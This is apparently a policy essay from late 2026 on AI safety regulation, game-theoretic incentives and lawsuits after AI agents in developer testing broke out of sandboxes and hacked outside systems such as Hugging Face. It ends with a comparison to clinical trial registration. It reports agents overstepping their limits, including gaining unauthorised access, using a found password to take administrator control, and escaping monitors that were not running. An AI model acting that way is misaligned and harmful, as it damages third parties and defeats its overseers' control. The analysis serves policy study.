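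It isn't entirely clear how far these articles apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 60 and 61 have probably applied since 2 August 2026, because they belong to a different chapter with that general starting date. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk were also postponed, and authorities may find it awkward to enforce the testing regime before those rules take effect.

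None of these requirements would have applied to OpenAI's hacking test. The company ran the test in what it believed was a sealed environment, and a general-purpose model isn't a high-risk system simply because it can hack. European law therefore requires an approved plan before a company tests recruitment software on volunteers, but not before it has hundreds of agents with their safeguards off try to break into computers. This difference makes sense only if laboratory tests can't affect anything outside the laboratory.

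### The same breach under each rule

| Rule | Was a report due? | Recipient | Deadline, counting from 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, according to the state | Office of Emergency Services | 4 August, had the breach qualified |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, not yet in force | State of New York | 23 July, had the law applied and the breach qualified |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No, not yet in force | State of Illinois | None in 2026 |
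| EU code of practice | Probably | AI Office and national authorities | 25 July |
| AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | No, since this wasn't a real-world test of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | None |

The incident-reporting rules in this table direct reports to a government, which might not pass a warning on. California law requires a hacked company to disclose a data breach, as KQED points out, but there is no equivalent for a company whose model did the hacking. If Hugging Face hadn't caught the intruders itself, it would have had to rely on OpenAI's goodwill for a warning.

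### Has the law changed what developers do?

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to serve as its framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of its safety measures under the European code. It kept its older Preparedness Framework, which it described in the announcement as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026).

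Having two documents matters because SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to comply with its own framework, and OpenAI has named the new one as that framework. California can therefore most easily enforce the promises OpenAI wrote for SB 53. These cover models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models in internal use that might get around oversight. OpenAI says it keeps the documents separate because the older framework defines catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power. That explanation is reasonable, though a wish to limit liability would also explain the split.

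OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months and to publish material changes within 30 days, the minimum SB 53 requires. Other promises are loose, since OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for advice and decides for itself whether an incident is reportable.

OpenAI could still face trouble over the security section of its framework, which states that its environments are "continuously monitored" and that models run in a sandbox with restricted outgoing connections. During the hacking tests that summer, the sandbox restricted connections, but not well enough, and the automated monitors that read a model's reasoning weren't running. The attorney general could argue that OpenAI broke its framework. OpenAI could reply that other security tools were running, one of which raised the alarm on 27 June, and that the passage is about preventing the theft of models, not about protecting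 outsiders from them. To be enforceable, the passage would have needed to specify which monitors run on which experiments.

It is much harder to find an experiment that a developer ran differently because of SB 53. The Future of Life Institute observed that companies improved their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which is evidence of an effect on written policies. The confidential summaries may have made companies think harder about internal use, but no outsider can check. The legislators who oversee the law don't seem to know either. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, complained that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

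She is uncertain because of how the law is designed. Before it took effect, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law contained no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, admitted that it "does a little, not enough".

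### Enforcement so far

Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, and the penalty can't exceed $1 million per violation. Since the penalty applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, a single violation costs at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and far less for the biggest developers. Bad publicity and legal costs probably deter companies more than the penalty does.

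Nobody appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 yet. In February, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters that his office was setting up an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The office was then investigating sexualised images made by xAI's chatbot, a case that has little to do with how developers run experiments.

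Bonta's investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, which became public in early September, is more relevant. It may not rest on SB 53. Bonta said he was watching whether the industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Politico reporting relayed by the newsletter Shopifreaks in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also has a binding agreement with OpenAI from 2025, when he cleared the company's restructuring. In it, OpenAI accepted security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

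The state may therefore have more power over OpenAI's experiments through general law and a one-off agreement than through its AI safety law. Fifteen states have also demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the breach, The Next Web reports. State investigations can force a company to hand over internal records, which METR's researchers could see only by invitation. But these investigations start after the damage is done, and the agreement binds only OpenAI.

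### Changes proposed since the breach

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposed changes would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve security throughout development. This would fill the most obvious gap in the law.

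However, OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident is narrow, covering only conduct that could get past another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would qualify, and the Medicare breach, in which an agent retrieved non-public data, probably would too. The takeover of the German wiki would not, because anyone could edit the wiki and nothing on it was confidential. The agents' takeover of one of OpenAI's own services would not qualify either, even though it came before the Hugging Face breach and reporting it might have led a regulator to ask questions in time.

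California's government has since gone further. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would let the state set minimum standards, widen incident reporting and order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. They would also require independent testing during training and development as well as at release (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Gillian Hadfield, who proposed a national registry of models, was among the advisers. Newsom had also recently signed a bill on independent organisations that verify AI systems and another creating a state registry of AI auditors.

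The new recommendations are not yet law. At a hearing on 27 October, Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). On 1 December, Newsom said that four legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he would order agencies to prepare for them before they passed. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds him in January, has promised to move quickly on independent verification, "full incident reporting" and "real shutdown authority" (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). Earlier bills lost some of their strongest provisions before they became law, so the new bills may be weakened too.

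### Low norm or enforceable promise?

SB 53 is narrow because a broader bill failed. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. SB 53 originally included independent audits from 2030. Late amendments removed them and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) says that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

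State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He may be right about reporting, but it's less clear that it would have prevented the breach. An annual audit could easily have missed a test that went wrong over a few weeks. OpenAI's engineers could have halted the run in June, but they advised against it, and no rule required them to stop.

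Critics of a narrow law tend to understate the case for it. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves developers free to experiment and lets legislators respond to demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* similarly presents the law, SB 53, as a way to gather evidence for later regulation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the dilemma behind this approach. If legislators act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that gathers evidence is a reasonable response to this dilemma.

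California seems to have collected very little of the evidence that mattered in 2026 through SB 53. The governor's office now refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. It gives no list, but that is many more than the public has heard about in any detail. A law meant to inform legislators should have routinely brought such cases to the state. Ziosi supports the general approach but thinks California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The definition of a reportable incident could be much broader without making the law less flexible, because requiring developers to report near misses doesn't restrict how they build models.

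A low legal standard may also give companies an excuse to disclose little. After Snow's testimony, OpenAI could accurately claim that California had required no report. But the company disclosed more than the law required, and its later disclosure procedure covers many smaller failures. The legal minimum evidently didn't limit what OpenAI disclosed, at least while reporters and legislators were paying close attention, though it would matter more when they weren't.

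SB 53 lets the state sue a developer that ignores its own framework. Before 2026, such a developer risked only embarrassment or, at most, a claim that it had misled consumers. But the law allows a company to replace a rule if it does so openly and explains why. In February, after SB 53 had taken effect, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. SB 53 can therefore discourage a developer from secretly breaking a stopping rule, but not from rewriting it before it becomes burdensome. It may even encourage developers to promise less, since the attorney general can enforce every specific commitment.

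By 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce the first official figures, in an anonymised report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the office applies the threshold that Snow described, the report may include few or none of the year's known break-ins.

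## What do competitive incentives predict?

A developer that delays a test to build a better sandbox bears the whole burden of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders whose servers might otherwise have been damaged. Economists have long studied choices like this, and several have modeled AI companies in particular. Their predictions of how much care companies will take differ, mostly because they make different assumptions about who suffers from an accident and who finds out about it.

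### Two companies and one sandbox

Suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to contain their hacking tests properly. The figures here are invented and in millions of dollars. Together the companies will earn 100 from their next models, split equally if they work at the same speed. Containment costs each company 10. If only one company skips it, that company releases first and takes 70. Each company that skips also causes an expected loss of 15 to each of them, because an accident drives customers away from the whole industry.

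| | B contains | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A contains** | A earns 40, B earns 40 | A earns 5, B earns 55 |
| **A skips** | A earns 55, B earns 5 | A earns 20, B earns 20 |

If B contains, A earns 55 by skipping and 40 by containing. If B skips, A earns 20 by skipping and 5 by containing. Whatever B does, A earns 15 more by skipping, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both skip and earn 20 each, although each would earn 40 if both contained.

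The dilemma depends on containment being slow. If skipping won a company only 2 of extra revenue instead of 20, it would gain 12 in all (the 2, plus the 10 it saved) and lose 15 through its own accidents. Each company would then contain its tests without being asked. So we should expect developers to take a test machine off the internet long before they let an outsider hold up a training run. (The game assumes that companies calculate. It can't explain the break-ins at Anthropic and Meta, where nobody had meant to leave the connection open.)

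### Fines, liability and repeated dealings

An expected fine of more than 15 would make both companies contain. But if the regulator catches one offence in ten, the fine has to exceed 150. California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million, which would only reduce the gain from 15 to 14 even if the state caught every offence.

Liability can be a stronger deterrent because it grows with the damage. Say that skipping containment creates a 5 per cent chance of an accident that costs outsiders 500, an expected loss of 25. A company that always had to pay for the damage would contain, because skipping would gain it only 15. If victims recover less than 60 per cent of their losses on average, skipping becomes profitable. It can also be profitable if the company can't pay full compensation. With only 200 in assets and insurance, its expected liability can't exceed 10, however much damage it does.

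The companies could also police each other if they face the same choice repeatedly. Each contains until it catches the other skipping, and from then on it skips too. A company that skips gains 15 once and then loses 20 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, containing is the better choice when 20δ/(1 − δ) is at least 15, which requires a δ of at least 3/7, or about 0.43. If a rival needs two rounds to notice, δ has to be at least 0.65. Such slow detection is realistic, since Google's break-ins took about four months to become public.

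This arrangement also fails if the companies believe that one round will decide the contest, because they would then have no later rounds to lose.

### Races that somebody wins

The best-known model of an AI race, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, assumes that safety slows a company down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out the model's assumptions. Each company has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. Its score is its capability minus its safety. The company with the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves every company with nothing.

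Close races are more dangerous because the leader has less room for precautions. In a simple example, two developers can see each other's capability and care only about winning, and each one's score is its capability minus its safety level. If the leader's capability is 0.8 and the rival's is 0.7, the rival can score 0.7 by dropping every precaution. The leader can then have a safety level of at most 0.1 without falling behind, which means at least a 90 per cent chance of disaster. Against a rival with a capability of 0.3, its safety level could be as high as 0.5.

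Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more competitors and greater hostility between them can make an AI race more dangerous. More surprisingly, so can better information about one another's capabilities. This is a problem for trial-style governance because developers would learn from a public registry of test results how close their rivals were. This is a reason to give some results to a regulator in confidence.

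In ordinary investment theory, a company delays an irreversible step when a mistake would be very costly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that if the winner gains a large advantage and everyone shares the catastrophe, the players go ahead as if the risk did not exist, no matter how large it is. The intuition is that a company can't escape a shared catastrophe by holding back if its rival will cause it anyway. In the two-company game, a company would then no longer cause itself a loss of 15 by skipping, so its gain from skipping would double to 30.

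These models fit a contest for decisive power better than they fit the accidents of 2026. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face didn't leave every developer with nothing, as a disaster in the models would, and the main victim wasn't in the race. Armstrong's model also assumes that every added safety measure slows a developer down, but a monitor that only reads logs causes very little delay. The race models are most convincing about pauses, vetoes and long reviews, which are meant to delay work.

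### Would trust be enough?

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield are more hopeful. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), they identify five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Four of them correspond to numbers in the two-company game.

| Condition | Meaning | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the other to be careful | Not a payoff |
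| Shared upside | Joint care is worth a lot | 40 each |
| Shared downside | Joint carelessness is costly | 20 each |
| Low exposure | A careful company loses little if its rival cheats | Not met: it falls to 5 |
| Low advantage | A cheat gains little from a careful rival | Not met: it rises to 55 |

With the original numbers, trust alone doesn't help, because a company that is certain its rival will behave well still earns more by cheating. But if cheating earned 35 instead of 55 and the other numbers stayed the same, a company would prefer to contain if it expected the other to contain (40 against 35), and to skip if it expected the other to skip (20 against 5). Both containing and both skipping would then be stable outcomes, and the companies would need only reassurance about each other to reach the better one, where both contain. Embedded assessors and shared incident reports could provide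 that reassurance without any fines.

Much of the disagreement over racing is about which of these two games the developers are playing. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think people often exaggerate the conflict of interests, partly because they pay too much attention to who is ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racers overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the hopeful case to governments, arguing that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

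Developers' own statements suggest the second game, in which each company prefers to stop if the others do. Anthropic's revised pause promise depends partly on what its competitors do, and several developers say they would stop if everyone else verifiably did. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would be willing to say the same, since it expects never to have to act on it. The statements would be stronger evidence if the companies agreed to inspections that could catch them cheating.

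### Promises with a penalty

The computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors use evolutionary game theory to model how care spreads among companies. In their models, companies copy whichever strategies have done well instead of working out the best one. In the baseline model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), a company has to complete a number of development steps to win. A safe company pays a cost at each step and completes one step per round. An unsafe company avoids that cost and moves faster, but risks a setback that hurts only itself. At 1.5 steps per round, it would finish 100 steps in 67 rounds.

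The outcome depends heavily on the length of the race. When the prize is close, companies that ignore safety tend to win, and society is worse off. But in some conditions faster development is better for everyone, so Han and his co-authors don't conclude that regulators should punish every risk. They assume that a setback hurts only the company that took the risk, whereas Armstrong's model assumes that disaster hits all the companies equally. Neither model includes a bystander like Hugging Face, so both leave out harm that a developer can cause to others without suffering it.

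*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) adds the option of joining a binding agreement to act safely. Companies can decline to join, and only those that break the agreement face a sanction, from their peers or from an institution. These commitments led to good outcomes in every version of the short race that Han and his co-authors studied, while punishing all risk-taking did not.

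A pledge with a penalty of 20 would solve the problem in the two-company game. Cheating would earn 35 (55 minus 20), less than the 40 from keeping the pledge. If the pledge takes effect only when both sign, neither company risks anything by signing.

The agreement in the model needs a penalty and somebody who can tell when a company has broken the agreement, so the model doesn't support voluntary promises in general. The White House commitment has no stated penalty, and a developer can avoid SB 53's penalty by rewriting its framework first.

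### Restraint that heads off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) considers companies that worry about the public rather than each other. In the model, people who want a law have to spend money and effort to get one, so firms can discourage them by voluntarily giving them enough of what they want.

For example, a strict law on AI experiments might be worth 30 to the public, and the campaign for it might cost 12. If developers volunteer restraint worth a little over 18, the law would add less than 12, so nobody campaigns. If the cost of campaigning falls to 5, say after a scandal, developers have to offer about 25 to prevent a campaign. If a campaign costs more than 30, they don't have to offer anything. In this model, voluntary restraint increases with the threat of a law but remains less than the law would have required.

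Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett similarly found that firms released fewer toxic chemicals where the threat of regulation was greater, using membership of conservation groups to measure that threat. They also identified conditions under which such self-regulation leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, because everyone avoids a political fight.

Those conditions are harder to meet for AI experiments. People who live near a factory can often find out what it emits, but the public can't compare two developers' sandboxes. A company can therefore calm legislators with a visible measure while skimping on one that outsiders can't check. Even modest measures may be enough to reduce demand for regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined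 to seek strict rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined, which gives AI developers a good reason to announce commitments together.

The theory fits the burst of new rules after the scandals of 2026. It fits less well in Washington, where the companies had little legislation to prevent. If they hoped instead to satisfy California, they offered too little.

### When silence gives nothing away

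Disclosure is a separate problem, because a company can contain its tests well and still hide the failures. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that companies will reveal everything even if no law requires it.

Suppose five developers had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 serious escapes last year. Customers know these numbers but not which developer had which. If all five stay silent, customers assume 2 for each, so the developers with 0 and 1 have a reason to publish. Once they do, the average among the silent ones rises to 3, so the developer with 2 publishes. That raises the average to 3.5, and the developer with 3 publishes. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only the developer with 4 silent, and customers can then infer its number.

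Competition can lead companies to disclose through unravelling, in which customers treat silence as a sign of bad results. This requires that customers know a result exists, that developers can prove theirs, and that publishing costs little. With AI experiments, customers often don't know whether there is anything to disclose. Suppose one developer in ten knows of an escape, and outsiders can't tell which one. Admitting the escape would cost that developer 100 in lost business and lawsuits. If every company stays silent, customers' suspicion costs each of them 10. The developer that had the escape therefore saves 90 by staying silent, and the others can't easily prove that nothing happened.

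A company has more reason to disclose an escape when someone else may reveal it. If the loss from exposure would be 150, disclosing becomes the better choice once the chance of exposure passes about two-thirds. Most of the disclosures in 2026 fit this pattern. A company also has a reason not to search its old logs, because it can't be accused of hiding an escape it never found.

A recent lawsuit offers some evidence of how much an AI developer can leave unpublished. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, summarised in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company told the state's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Some of these cases may have been trivial, but the public had heard about only a few of them in any detail. OpenAI had also warned dozens of other organisations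 that its agents had entered their systems, so it had told more affected parties than the public knew about.

If an outside registry lists a hacking test before it starts, everyone knows that a result exists, and a missing result looks bad. Developers might then publish most results without a separate requirement to do so. But a developer with something to hide gains nothing by registering, so the hard part is getting developers to register voluntarily.

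### Lawsuits

The plaintiffs in the lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach are a nonprofit and the state of California, not a class of victims. The nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on a statute in force since January that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. If courts apply it, developers lose an obvious defence. But the statute refers to harm to the plaintiff, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

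California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general public nuisance and unfair competition law, not on SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, after assuring the public that it kept them under strict control.

The state is seeking $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the total would be little more than $200,000, but it could instead count, for example, each person misled. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits, and it wants an injunction that could make containment a court-ordered duty. These remedies could hurt OpenAI far more than the per-violation penalties.

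OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory faces. The two-company game partly supports this reply. If only A faces liability, A contains and earns 5, while B skips containment and earns 55. This is arguably a reason for the state to apply the same standard to the other developers, not to leave OpenAI alone.

Lawsuits can also discourage candour. The complaint cites OpenAI's admission that it learned of the attack days late as evidence of "alarming gaps" in its monitoring. According to Stanciuc, the state says OpenAI answered a September subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. A lawyer might well advise another developer to describe its safeguards vaguely and its failures briefly. Protecting prompt reports from use in court would make developers less afraid to be candid, but it would also deprive victims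 of useful evidence.

### Investors, insurers, customers and staff

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to describe its risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, contains 69,800 words about them, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. In the prospectus, Anthropic discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and reached someone's personal information. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also warns that misaligned models inside the company could undermine its research and operate outside its controls.

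This disclosure is voluntary only in that nobody forced Anthropic to go public. The newsletter The State of AI points out that a company can be liable for what it states in a risk factor, whereas warning the public about AI had carried little risk for Anthropic and helped its brand. The filing is also written for investors, and Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that it has little about the risks to everyone else. A company can also satisfy securities law by describing a danger without reducing it.

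Shareholders may push developers toward or away from voluntary governance. OpenAI is preparing a share offering, and Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, expects the company's handling of the breach to affect the price. By early August, OpenAI had spent 3 million hours of chip time on the investigation, worth perhaps $7 million. But Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its success depends on having the best models, and that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will host embedded evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

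Insurers could act as private regulators by refusing to cover a developer that runs tests without monitors, but only for losses they are willing to cover. Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could pay for a catastrophe. Insurers would then face the same problem as the company with 200 in assets and a bill for 500. Insurance might improve how developers handle ordinary break-ins but do little about the worst risks.

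Customers don't reliably reward restraint. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. The dispute was about how customers may use a model, not how Anthropic runs experiments, but it shows that a large buyer can punish a developer for setting limits. Businesses with data to protect have more reason to reward good containment, if they can tell which developers provide it.

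Safety-minded staff have some influence because they are valuable and can leave. One recruit, Coxon, joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

Developers often cite competition with China as a reason not to slow down. This is a serious argument against a long pause by American companies alone, because their promises to one another don't bind Chinese developers. It is a weak argument against sealing a test network, and it gives no reason to avoid telling a hacked company what happened. The attorneys general of fifteen states have asked for something between a long pause and these smaller measures. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a demand that OpenAI stop the kind of testing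 that led to the breach until it can show that it can test safely.

### Which rules each model expects

None of these theories was written about registries or monitoring boards, so applying them takes some interpretation.

| Model | What developers adopt by themselves | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Containment and monitoring that cost almost no time | Outside approval, slow staging and costly stopping rules |
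| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Nothing that delays deployment | Any pause, however great the danger |
| Askell, Brundage and Hadfield | Outside review, monitoring and perhaps stopping rules, if rivals can check on each other | Rules that rivals could secretly break for a large gain |
| Han and co-authors, without commitments | Containment, if the race is long and accidents hurt the careless company | Most precautions when the prize is close |
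| Han and co-authors, with sanctioned commitments | Whatever they pledge, including stopping rules | Pledges that cost nothing to break |
| Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett | Visible measures somewhat weaker than the law they fear | Measures that outsiders can't see |
| Theory of disclosure | Reports on tests that outsiders know about | Registration, and reports of hidden failures |

Developers' conduct in late 2026 fits the self-regulation model best, since they adopted mostly visible rules that didn't require registration or outside approval. The race models also predict that no outsider would get a veto. But OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits them less well, because a company that expects a single race to settle everything shouldn't give up a release over a bad test. Perhaps OpenAI expects to deal with the same customers, courts and investors for years. It may also have given up less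 than it seemed to, since a successor soon followed.

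## What made medical researchers register trials and report results?

A company with something to hide has little to gain from registering its experiments. Before 2005, many drug companies did not enter trials in the American registry even when the law required it. In 2005, the number of registered trials rose by 73 per cent in under five months, without any new law. In 2007, Congress threatened sponsors with fines of up to $10,000 a day for withholding results. More sponsors now report results, but many still don't, and the FDA has yet to fine anyone.

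### A duty without a penalty

Congress first required sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for trials, to register some of them in 1997. The law covered trials that needed the FDA's permission and tested treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. It didn't require sponsors to report results. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trial Listings and Results Go Public*, the main aim was to help patients with diseases such as cancer and AIDS find trials they could join.

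The FDA later compared the public registry with its own files. BioSpace's *FDA: Most Drug Makers Skip Study Listings* reported that in 2002 companies had registered only 48 per cent of the cancer trials they should have, while the government's National Cancer Institute had registered more than 90 per cent. FDA officials pointed out that the law carried no penalties. The companies could not easily claim ignorance of the law, because the agency had published guidance three times by then and also sent them more than 2,000 letters in 2003.

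The letters may have helped a little. By the summer of 2004, seven years after Congress passed the law, companies had registered only 66 per cent of the trials it covered, against 95 per cent for those funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to the National Cancer Institute's *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*. The 2002 figure covers only cancer trials, so the true improvement could be smaller or larger.

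### The suit against GlaxoSmithKline

In June 2004, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud over its antidepressant Paxil. He alleged that the company had run at least five trials of the drug in children and teenagers but published only one. The unpublished trials had failed to show that Paxil worked in young patients, and suggested that it might make some of them more likely to think about suicide. No law required the company to publish the trials, so Spitzer argued instead that it had deceived the doctors who prescribed the drug.

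GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing but settled in August. It paid $2.5 million, a trivial sum for a drug that earned billions, and agreed to post summaries of its drug trials since December 2000 on a public register. The settlement bound only GlaxoSmithKline, but Eli Lilly promised a register of its own, and the industry's American trade association opened a shared database of results that autumn. The drug companies' response resembled what AI developers did after the breaches of 2026 and had a similar weakness, because companies that hadn't been sued could decide what to post.

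In September 2004, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. The withdrawal led to more accusations of hidden data. Deborah Zarin, who ran the federal registry, said in *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies* that experts had long called for registries, but the public understood their importance only after Vioxx and Paxil. But she dated the "avalanche" of registrations to an announcement by a group of journal editors.

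### The editors' ultimatum

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) includes the editors of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*. In September 2004, it announced that its members would stop publishing unregistered trials. Researchers had to register any trial that began on or after 1 July 2005 before they enrolled the first patient. They had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way. The registry had to be free to read and run by a non-profit body. *The ICMJE and URM*, a history of the committee, notes that only the US federal registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, qualified at the time.

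Drug companies and researchers at first objected to registering trials. Bhatt (2008), in *Registration of clinical trials*, recalls that they feared extra work and losing competitive secrecy, but then complied in overwhelming numbers.

*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the registry grew from 13,153 entries on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October, four weeks after the second deadline. Most of the new entries were interventional trials, in which researchers assign a treatment instead of just observing patients.

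| Who registered the trial | Interventional trials, 20 May 2005 | Interventional trials, 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Industry | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

There was no comparison group, and the scandals were still fresh, so the editors can't take credit for every new entry. But the timing is hard to explain otherwise, because registrations spiked in the weeks around 13 September, a date that mattered only to people who hoped to publish. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found a peak in the same month in a Japanese registry, which no American law or lawsuit would explain. (Registrations there then fell back below 40 a month for over two years, probably in part because researchers had cleared their backlog.)

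The editors also got companies to register trials that the 1997 law didn't cover. In May, companies had registered 77 trials that didn't need the FDA's permission, and by October they had registered 1,348.

Many entries contained little information. In May, 120 of Merck's 132 entries used a term such as "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. ICMJE (2005) then warned that editors would treat uninformative entries as inadequate, and by October only one of Merck's 184 entries did so. Companies were less forthcoming about a trial's main outcome, which the registry let them leave blank. Pfizer filled in this field in 221 of its 224 new entries, but Novartis did so in only 8 of 239. An entry without a main outcome shows that a trial exists, but readers can't use it to tell whether the company later swapped a disappointing measure for a flattering one.

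Editors also did not always apply their own registration rule. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites research published in 2009 that found 28 per cent of the trials in ten leading journals were still unregistered.

### Fewer good results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared trial results from before and after registration became normal. It covered all 55 large trials of drugs and food supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) had funded between 1970 and 2012. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57 per cent) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000 onwards, when researchers registered their main outcomes in advance, 2 of 25 did (8 per cent).

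The obvious explanation for the drop is that researchers used to choose their main outcome after seeing the data. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health, which an earlier team might well have presented as the main result. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether the drop occurred because later trials compared new drugs with tougher alternatives or because industry sponsorship had changed the results, and neither explained it.

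But every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so we can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. For example, ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to show an extra benefit. Registration probably explains a good part of the fall from 57 to 8 per cent, but we can't determine how much from 55 trials.

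A frontier developer testing a model for dangerous abilities has the opposite temptation, because it usually wants to find none. If developers registered these tests, we should therefore expect them to report alarming results more often.

### A law with fines that nobody pays

Journals could refuse an unregistered trial, but they couldn't do much about a registered trial whose sponsor never wrote it up. Congress addressed this in 2007, and sponsors now have to post the results of most trials beyond the first phase within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, whether or not a journal publishes them. The FDA can fine sponsors that don't, and the NIH can withhold grants. The government took until 2016 to write the detailed rules, which came into force in January 2017.

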